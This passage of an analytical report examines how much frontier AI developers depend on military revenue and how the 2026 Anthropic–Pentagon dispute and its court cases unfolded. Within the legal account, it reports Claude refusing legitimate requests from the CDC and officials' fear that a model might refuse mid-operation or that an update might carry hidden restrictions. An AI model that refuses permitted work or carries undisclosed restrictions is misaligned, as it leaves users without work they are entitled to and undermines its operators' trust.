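The earlier figure of $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's accounting method. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic can count the whole $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The choice between the two figures makes no practical difference to the military share, since $100 million is 0.2% of $50 billion and 0.14% of $70 billion, but comparing the two companies' revenues requires an adjustment.

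As of March 2026, the largest federal payment to OpenAI on the public record came from a $3.5 million contract to train staff at the military's cyber warfare headquarters to use OpenAI's platform. Poulson found the contract, as described in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Together with $2 million from the separate frontier AI agreement, it brings the total to $5.5 million, or 0.04% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

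### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google, Microsoft and Amazon do not publish what they earn from the military, but their total revenue limits the share that any known contract could represent. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, and Amazon had more than $700 billion. Microsoft had about $280 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. A contract worth $100 million a year would be about 0.025% of Alphabet's revenue.

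Cloud computing is the bigger military business for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave them and Oracle a shared cloud contract that runs until 2028, with a ceiling of $9 billion. If one company had won every order and the Pentagon had spent the full amount, it would have received about $1.6 billion a year, or 0.6% of Microsoft's revenue, 0.4% of Alphabet's and 0.2% of Amazon's. The companies also sell the Pentagon other things, such as Microsoft's office software, and some of their intelligence contracts are secret. Even several times as much military business would still be well under 10% of each company's revenue.

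A division can depend on the government much more than company-wide figures show. Amazon, for instance, built separate data centres for secret and top-secret work, and their managers have few customers outside government. Those managers may have some influence inside Amazon, but an executive deciding for the whole company has little financial reason to put the Pentagon first.

### SpaceX and xAI

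SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and now sells AI models alongside rocket launches and satellite internet. It depends on the government far more than the other frontier developers do, and almost all of that dependence comes from its space business. According to Mint, SpaceX described strong relationships with US agencies as critical to its business in its listing documents.

In April 2025 the Space Force chose SpaceX for 28 national security launches, to be ordered over about five years, with an expected value of $5.9 billion. That is roughly $1.2 billion a year, or nearly 8% of the $15.5 billion in revenue that Elon Musk expected SpaceX to earn in 2025. The total government share is well above 8%, because this figure leaves out NASA's payments and Starshield, the version of the Starlink satellite network that SpaceX sells to governments.

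xAI's agreement with the Pentagon is tiny next to these launch contracts, but it was large for xAI itself. Press reports put xAI's revenue at about $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, leaving aside the social network X. This is roughly $430 million a year, so the contract's full $100 million a year would have amounted to 23%. The initial $2 million was under 0.5%.

A small developer can therefore have strong reasons to please the Pentagon even when a large one does not. Since xAI's merger with SpaceX, its AI contract hardly matters to its parent's revenue, but SpaceX has billions of dollars of other government business to protect. If SpaceX's managers disagreed with the Pentagon about how the military uses Grok, they would also have to consider the effect on the company's rocket business.

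### Palantir and Anduril

Palantir, whose Maven Smart System many military users rely on, depends heavily on government customers. In the second quarter of 2025, the US government provided about $426 million of its $1.0 billion in revenue, or 42%, and all governments together provided 55%. Palantir's US government revenue rose 90% to $809 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Observer (2026). The US government's share of revenue was probably still around 40%, because sales to American businesses have also been growing very quickly.

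These figures include civilian agencies, so the Pentagon's share is lower. But Palantir would be a much smaller company without its government customers. Its US government revenue in one quarter was about four times the maximum value of Anthropic's two-year contract.

Anduril makes drones, missiles and the software that controls them, and nearly all of its known customers are armed forces or other government agencies. As a private company, it doesn't publish full accounts, but it said its 2024 revenue was about $1 billion. A contract worth $100 million a year would have been about a tenth of that.

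Palantir and Anduril have Army agreements with ceilings of $10 billion and $20 billion, each lasting up to ten years. Observer quotes Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, describing the $20 billion agreement as "just a contract vehicle" with no money attached. The first order under it was for $87.7 million, or 0.4% of the ceiling. Palantir's agreement replaced 75 separate contracts and Anduril's replaced more than 120 purchases, so part of each ceiling is money the Army might have spent with the company anyway.

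A company in Palantir's position would find it hard to refuse its main customer, while a company that gets 1% of its revenue from the same customer could give up the contract. But that 1% is only the direct loss. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a dispute with the government can also drive away commercial customers.

### What the figures miss

Sales through other companies are probably the largest gap. Anthropic's models reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. CNA's *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to sell to defence agencies through Amazon's cloud business. If the Army pays Palantir $10 million for software and Palantir spends $1 million of that on Claude, the Army's records show a payment to Palantir, and Anthropic's accounts may show a sale to a business. Neither would count as a government contract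 for Anthropic, though the money came from the Army. The same happens when an aircraft manufacturer's engineers use Claude on a fighter programme.

Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's ban gives some idea of the amounts. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026) summarises the March 2026 court filings. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. This is more than the $100 million a year that the July 2025 agreement allowed, so the expected business must have included more than that agreement. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work were at risk, and that revenue from defence contractors was also at risk.

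Anthropic was asking a court to stop the ban, so it had a reason to state its losses as high as it credibly could. Even so, the amounts are small relative to its total revenue. The $150 million was 0.8% of the $19 billion run-rate that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that month. A Pentagon-related total of $500 million would have been about 1% of the more than $50 billion that Anthropic is on course to earn in 2026.

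Public records are also incomplete and sometimes wrong. Other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts used for the July 2025 awards, do not appear on USAspending, the government's main public website for federal spending. Poulson adds that the government has been ending anonymous access to another procurement database, so viewing OpenAI's Cyber Command contract required a login. A security researcher inserted two fake OpenAI subcontracts, worth $1 each, into official records to show that it could be done. Poulson had earlier found a fraudulent entry that listed a $1 billion payment from Palantir to itself.

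Secret contracts may not appear in any public database, and outsiders cannot estimate them well. But they count towards a company's total revenue, and a company preparing to list its shares must have its accounts audited. Secret spending large enough to bring the Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue to 10% would be hard to reconcile with the figure in the company's prospectus.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much the military uses a model. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, according to the government's central purchasing agency, GSA (2025). At that price, a department could have thousands of regular users and contribute almost nothing to the developer's revenue. Developers make such offers because they hope that agencies will pay full price once their staff rely on the product.

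### Could military sales become important later?

A company deciding how to treat the Pentagon will consider future sales as well as current ones. Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic's public-sector run-rate revenue quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. Before the ban, the company expected this revenue to exceed $500 million during 2026 and to reach "multiple billions" within five years.

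If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, that would be under 4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026, and the company will presumably be larger in five years. The Pentagon's share will rise only if its spending on frontier models grows faster than other customers' spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October 2026 alone.

Most of the money the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 was for machines rather than software. The request totalled $13.4 billion, and it was the first time these systems had their own section of the budget. About $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, and another $2.6 billion was for vehicles on land, at sea and under water. Only $1.2 billion, or 9%, was for software to connect and run these systems, and much of that was probably for navigation and control programs unrelated to language models. Even if Anthropic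 had won all $1.2 billion, the money would have equalled only 1.5% of its October run-rate.

The request for fiscal 2027 is several times larger, at more than $50 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but that money too is mainly for drones and other uncrewed systems. Anduril and other manufacturers stand to gain the most. If a tenth of a $50 billion budget went to frontier developers, their $5 billion would equal about 4% of the combined run-rate of Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress had not approved a full-year defence budget by early December 2026. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, and such laws generally prevent the Pentagon from starting new programmes.

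These budget lines don't include all AI spending. Intelligence agencies have separate budgets, and a command can pay for AI out of its ordinary budget for software or office work. The Pentagon could also decide to spend much more. The $8.1 billion a year needed to reach 10% of Anthropic's October revenue is about 1% of the annual defence budget, so Congress could fund it.

The Pentagon's share of revenue could also rise if commercial sales fell. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and would still owe most of that money if businesses cut their spending on AI. If its revenue dropped to $30 billion a year, for example, $3 billion in military sales would make up 10% of it. A company with large fixed bills and shrinking sales would find it much harder to turn down a government customer that pays reliably.

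## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most a few per cent of its revenue when it signed and far less by 2026. But when the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the government ended the contract, and President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

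### From the contract to the ban

Much of what is known about the negotiations comes from emails and sworn statements in the California case. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret projects. In July 2025 the two signed the agreement with the $200 million ceiling.

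Anthropic placed fewer restrictions on military customers than on commercial ones. Military customers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. The usage policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Pentagon officials had not identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before March 2026.

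In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" term, which Hegseth's January memo then required in all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael traded draft wording by email from December until early March, while both sides argued in public.

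Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence.

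Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted his order on social media. Hegseth then posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

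### What each side feared

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to use in them, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to deal with. He described both limits as advice from people who knew the model's weaknesses, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

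The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the disputed uses, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objected to a company having a say in military operations at all, and worried most that a model might refuse at the wrong moment. If a missile-defence system used Claude to sort incoming objects, and Claude treated a request to rank them as forbidden autonomous targeting, the operators might have only seconds to find another way. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

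At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, similarly argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty for critical missions.

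The Pentagon cited two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael also said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic filed with the court identify the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

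The health agency's experience is good evidence that a model's trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, although the military was using a different version of the model. The Maduro episode is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere in an operation, but it suggests that the two sides could argue about what a limit covered while troops were in action.

Signing an "all lawful uses" term would not have removed this danger, because a model's refusals come from its training, not the contract. The government's lawyers came close to admitting this when they told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what rights the contract gave the Pentagon.

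Michael's original memo had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government dropped that claim and argued instead that a new version might contain hidden restrictions. The Pentagon tests each new version before deciding whether to install it, but no test can cover every situation, so hidden restrictions are a reasonable worry with any language model. The government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than its competitors'.

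### Why the two laws led to different results

Congress passed the law now known as 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010 because it worried that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code or counterfeit parts in military systems. The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to agencies across the government. Under either law, officials can exclude a supplier only if they find that doing so is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available.

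| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
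| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the only court allowed to review it |
| Result | Designation struck down on 27 August | Designation upheld on 25 September |

Anthropic argued that both laws were aimed at hostile or deceptive conduct. This was easy to show for 10 U.S.C. 3252, which uses the word "adversary". Under 41 U.S.C. 4713, the case depended largely on whether a company can "manipulate" its own product by openly training it to refuse certain tasks.

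### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. The administration removed the labels and took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

Her final ruling in August rested on four main findings. She held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition, because Congress was concerned with covert attacks, not with a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the decision was arbitrary, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

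Lin thought the government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Days before he called Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered forcing it to supply the military. In April, a month after the designation, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's new cybersecurity model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

The case for the designation rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. The memo relied partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin treated that reliance as direct evidence of retaliation.

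Michael's "very close" email is perhaps the most damaging evidence. He described Anthropic as an unacceptable national security threat on 2 March and was trying to sign a contract with it on 4 March. A large department might well keep negotiating with a company while its security staff investigate it, but Michael was doing both jobs himself.

Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and did not order it to buy anything from Anthropic. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

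### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more deferential from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 while they considered the case. They did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, and thought the risk of financial harm to one company was "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

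The same judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" its ordinary meaning of skilfully arranging or controlling something. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that its motives did not matter under this law.

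Katsas also cited the health agency's refused requests and the dispute over the overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could change Claude Gov after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

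Anthropic argued that ending its contracts in the ordinary way would have been less damaging. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the Pentagon would have had to give the same security reasons, which would have hurt the company's reputation just as much. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

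Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "otherwise manipulate" had to mean something similar to the words before it, such as "sabotage", and so covered only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government treat as a threat any contractor that enforced contract limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive, so the two courts' readings of the two laws are compatible. Their findings on retaliation are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements had led to the punishment. The D.C. Circuit majority attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term, noting that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. The findings differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and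 Hegseth's social media posts, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal determination under 41 U.S.C. 4713. But Hegseth made both determinations on the same day, about the same dispute.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" is also awkward because it seems to cover the companies that replaced Anthropic. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and runs them behind filters it can update, which arguably gives it more control over the military's use than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement, but that doesn't change what OpenAI does to the model.

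The law might also cover ordinary software companies. National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and so could "deny" the government access. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the Pentagon could use the law to pressure suppliers over commercial terms (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The Pentagon would still have to show that exclusion was necessary, but the court's majority was willing to defer to its judgment on that.

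### Who cannot use Claude now?

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A week later, Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request along with former national security officials and Catholic theologians, Foretek (2026) reports. Panetta and the theologians had already supported Anthropic before the September ruling, when 15 briefs supported the company and one, from Thayer, supported the Pentagon.

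On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, while the request was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

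The September ruling remains in force in the meantime. Lin's permanent injunction also stands, so the legal position depends on who is using Claude and for whom.

| User | Position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Pentagon offices | May not use Anthropic's products without an exemption |
| Pentagon contractors, in their Pentagon work | May not use them where their contracts or Pentagon instructions apply the ban |
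| Pentagon contractors, in other work | May use them |
| Civilian agencies and their contractors | May use them, because Lin blocked Trump's order |
| Other businesses and individuals | May use them |

The rules for contractors are less clear in practice. In mid-October, the Pentagon had no formal exclusion order and was relying on changes to individual contracts, instructions from agencies and requests for contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. Steptoe adds that the Pentagon had suggested some systems must be free of these products even when a contractor isn't using them for Pentagon work, which may go beyond what the law allows.

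### How the ban spreads through contractors

Many companies that work for the Pentagon also have civilian customers, and they use the same staff and software for both. A hypothetical engineering firm might have 10,000 employees, 1,000 of whom do Pentagon work. If the ban covers only those 1,000, the firm can keep Claude for the other 9,000, but it would have to maintain two sets of programming tools and make sure that nobody used the wrong one. It might find it simpler to drop Claude altogether, and Anthropic would then lose 10,000 users instead of 1,000.

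Some uses of Claude are hard to classify. A contractor's accounting software may run on Claude and help with a Pentagon contract only indirectly. A contractor may also use another company's product without knowing that it includes Claude. A contractor that wrongly certifies that it does not use Claude could face legal trouble, which is another reason to remove anything doubtful. In the 1990s, the Pentagon's accounting rules similarly led companies to keep their military and civilian work apart.

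Hegseth's post of 27 February went much further than the formal ban. Taken literally, it would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, from hosting or selling Claude. The government later admitted it had no legal basis for this, but by then several law firms had warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The post therefore affected private companies for about a month before Lin blocked it.

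During that month, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Technology trade groups told Lin that their members were ending contracts and freezing partnerships, and that some had to rebuild products that used Claude.

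### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's direct loss was small compared with its revenue. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and Anthropic also lost the further Pentagon business it had expected to win.

Anthropic estimated that the wider harm would be far larger. It told Lin that the full set of government measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had separately put the Pentagon-related revenue at risk in the hundreds of millions, so most of the claimed loss would have had to come from customers avoiding the company for other reasons, such as fear of government disapproval.

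This estimate was a forecast that assumed all the measures would stay in place, but Lin blocked most of them after four weeks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions in lost business, but the company has not published figures to check this against.

Anthropic's total run-rate revenue more than quadrupled between early March and the end of October. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

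This growth shows that the ban did not cripple Anthropic, but the ban may still have harmed it. A loss of $3 billion in 2026, for example, would be about 6% of the roughly $50 billion the company expects to earn, and would be hard to spot amid such fast growth. Lin gave little weight to the growth because her March order had removed many of the measures that Anthropic said would hurt it.

The dispute may have won Anthropic some customers. In their April order, the appeals judges cited evidence that the company had gained financially, and Amodei's statement that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). These gains could offset some of the company's lost revenue, but they do little for the sales team that lost the Pentagon as a customer.

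Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the February order and the designation might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions" (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company expects that some customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A bank planning to build its customer service around Claude, for instance, might want a promise of help switching to another model if the government intervened again. The June export restrictions gave customers another reason to ask for such protection.

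These warnings show that Anthropic considers its relationship with the government a risk to sales unrelated to the military, but they are not forecasts. Companies list a wide range of possible dangers in a prospectus, partly because shareholders may sue over any they leave out, and Anthropic's list fills about 94 pages.

### How rivals and their staff responded

OpenAI announced its preliminary agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits and that the Pentagon should offer the same terms to every developer. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic but still took the business. Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

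Amodei was much harsher in an internal memo that leaked in early March. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He also thought the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and favoured AI regulation. He later apologised for the memo's tone.

Some consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American App Store that weekend, and many people said they were deleting ChatGPT. Within days OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance in its agreement. The backlash did no lasting damage to OpenAI's sales, which by October were running at nearly four times their 2025 level.

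Some employees of the rival companies also objected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement in March. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking openly about the technology's risks.

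OpenAI, Google and xAI all joined the Pentagon's classified-network agreements in May. No frontier developer other than Anthropic is known to have refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted exclusion.

### Could another developer refuse?

Anthropic was unusually well placed to refuse. It earned very little from the government, its other sales were growing quickly, and it had a cybersecurity model that officials wanted even after they had called the company a threat. A developer would have had more to lose if it were small, as xAI was in 2025, or if its parent company had launch contracts to protect, as xAI's does now. Anthropic's success since the ban is therefore weak evidence that other developers could refuse and still succeed.

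It is also hard to tell whether the punishment of Anthropic made its rivals more compliant. Before the ban, Hegseth said that other suppliers never raised such concerns, which suggests that some were already willing to accept his terms. OpenAI's limits on surveillance became stricter after the ban, probably because of public criticism. But if a company quietly dropped a demand to avoid the same punishment, there would be little public evidence of it, since most of the contract terms are secret.

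The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusal riskier for every developer. A developer that avoided selling directly to the Pentagon would still be exposed, because 41 U.S.C. 4713 also lets the government exclude a company's products from its contractors' work. Many of Anthropic's military users had reached Claude through one such contractor, Palantir.

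## How else does military demand shape what developers do?

The risk of exclusion gives every developer a reason to satisfy the Pentagon, but it is not evidence that any developer has changed its behaviour. Such a change counts as military influence here only if the military wanted it first and other explanations fit the facts less well. The main alternatives are competition for civilian customers, domestic politics and the founders' own views.

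Military demand can act through competition, as when a developer relaxes its rules because a rival might win a Pentagon contract. Relaxing them to match a rival's popular chatbot is a response to civilian demand instead. The test will also miss any influence that leaves no public trace.

### Three changes of policy

OpenAI, Meta and Google all loosened their rules on military use within 13 months.

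| Developer and date | Old rule | New rule | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No using the service to harm people or to "develop or use weapons" | Clearer rules, and cybersecurity work with DARPA |
| Meta, November 2024 | No "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | Same ban, with an exception for the US government, some allies and their contractors | American security, and making American open models the world standard |
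| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of banned uses; Google weighs benefits against risks | Global competition, and a belief that democracies should lead in AI |

OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) made it public two days later. A spokesperson first said the company wanted rules that were easier to remember, then added that it also wanted to pursue some national security work. OpenAI was already helping DARPA develop tools to secure open-source software. According to a fuller statement in Army Technology, it was unclear whether the old ban on military uses allowed this work.

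OpenAI's change comes closest of the three to passing the test, because the DARPA work came first and the company gave it as a reason. But the Pentagon was hardly pressing for language models at the time. Its deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had said two months earlier that most available AI products were not mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the new wording could open a lucrative market, and by October Lazzaro (2024) was covering OpenAI's efforts to sell to the military. Fortune (2024) reported that in November most of the armed forces' work with generative AI still consisted of small projects and tests. OpenAI therefore seems to have made the change mainly in the hope of future sales.

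Meta's case is weaker evidence that military demand shapes what developers do. Its Llama models have published weights, and the usage policy for Llama 3 prohibited military use. Clegg (2024), then Meta's policy chief, announced an exception in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and named about 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, which was using Llama to write code and analyse data. Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities. Defence contractors clearly wanted the models, but Meta had other reasons to act. AIhub (2024) points out that the announcement came three days after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had reworked Llama for military purposes. Meta was also campaigning for governments to favour open models, and Fortune (2024) counted 13 uses of "open source" in Clegg's post.

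Meta never dropped its general ban on military use. Its policy for Llama 4, released in 2025 and preserved by ScanCode LicenseDB, still applies the ban to everyone outside the exception. In September 2025, Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extended the exception to more allies and described the headsets and other wearable equipment the company was developing for soldiers with Anduril.

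In its 2018 AI principles, Google banned weapons work but said it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In the 2025 version, announced in *Responsible AI*, Google replaced the banned uses with three broad aims and a promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

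Several explanations fit Google's change to its principles about equally well. Google may have wanted Pentagon business, and it won an agreement five months later. It may also have been responding to competitors moving into defence, since Anthropic had partnered with Palantir in November 2024 and OpenAI with Anduril that December. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that the change came two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended. Google was facing two federal antitrust cases, so it had reason to want good relations with the new administration whether or not the Pentagon bought anything.

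### Accepting the Pentagon's terms

The "all lawful uses" term is better evidence of military influence than any of these policy changes, because the Pentagon explicitly asked for it. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI accepted the term for GenAI.mil and removed some restrictions from their models. It does not specify which restrictions were removed, or whether they were in the models' training or in filters around them.

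Google's case meets all three parts of the test. Civilian customers had not asked it to give up its say over military use, and it had promised the opposite seven years earlier. xAI's case is harder to judge. Elon Musk had always promoted Grok as less restricted than competing models, so he might have accepted the term gladly.

Google's agreement for classified networks, signed in April 2026, allows "any lawful government purpose". It rules out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance without human oversight, but also states that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google could object if it thought the military had broken these limits, but without a veto it would find them hard to enforce.

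### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

OpenAI published five pages of national security principles thirty months after it deleted its ban on military use. In them, it says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment and accountability", or attempts to evade the law or official oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations, intelligence work or help choosing targets, although it promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of targeting.

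The July principles require people to decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, where and for how long, but not to approve every attack. A commander could apparently send out drones to destroy any tank they found in a particular valley over the next two hours. In February, OpenAI described its red line more simply, as a ban on directing autonomous weapons. The July principles are closer to the contract, which forbids directing such weapons only where law or policy requires human control.

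The wording also resembles the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Sharing the phrase makes agreement easier but leaves the two sides to decide what "appropriate" means. The ban on mass surveillance covers a government's own population and anyone else within its jurisdiction, so it does not protect people abroad.

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the company consulted David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, held listening sessions for staff, and involved employees from its research and safety teams. OpenAI says it supports laws to limit the highest-risk military uses. It also says elected governments should settle such questions rather than companies alone, a point the Pentagon had made in its dispute with Anthropic.

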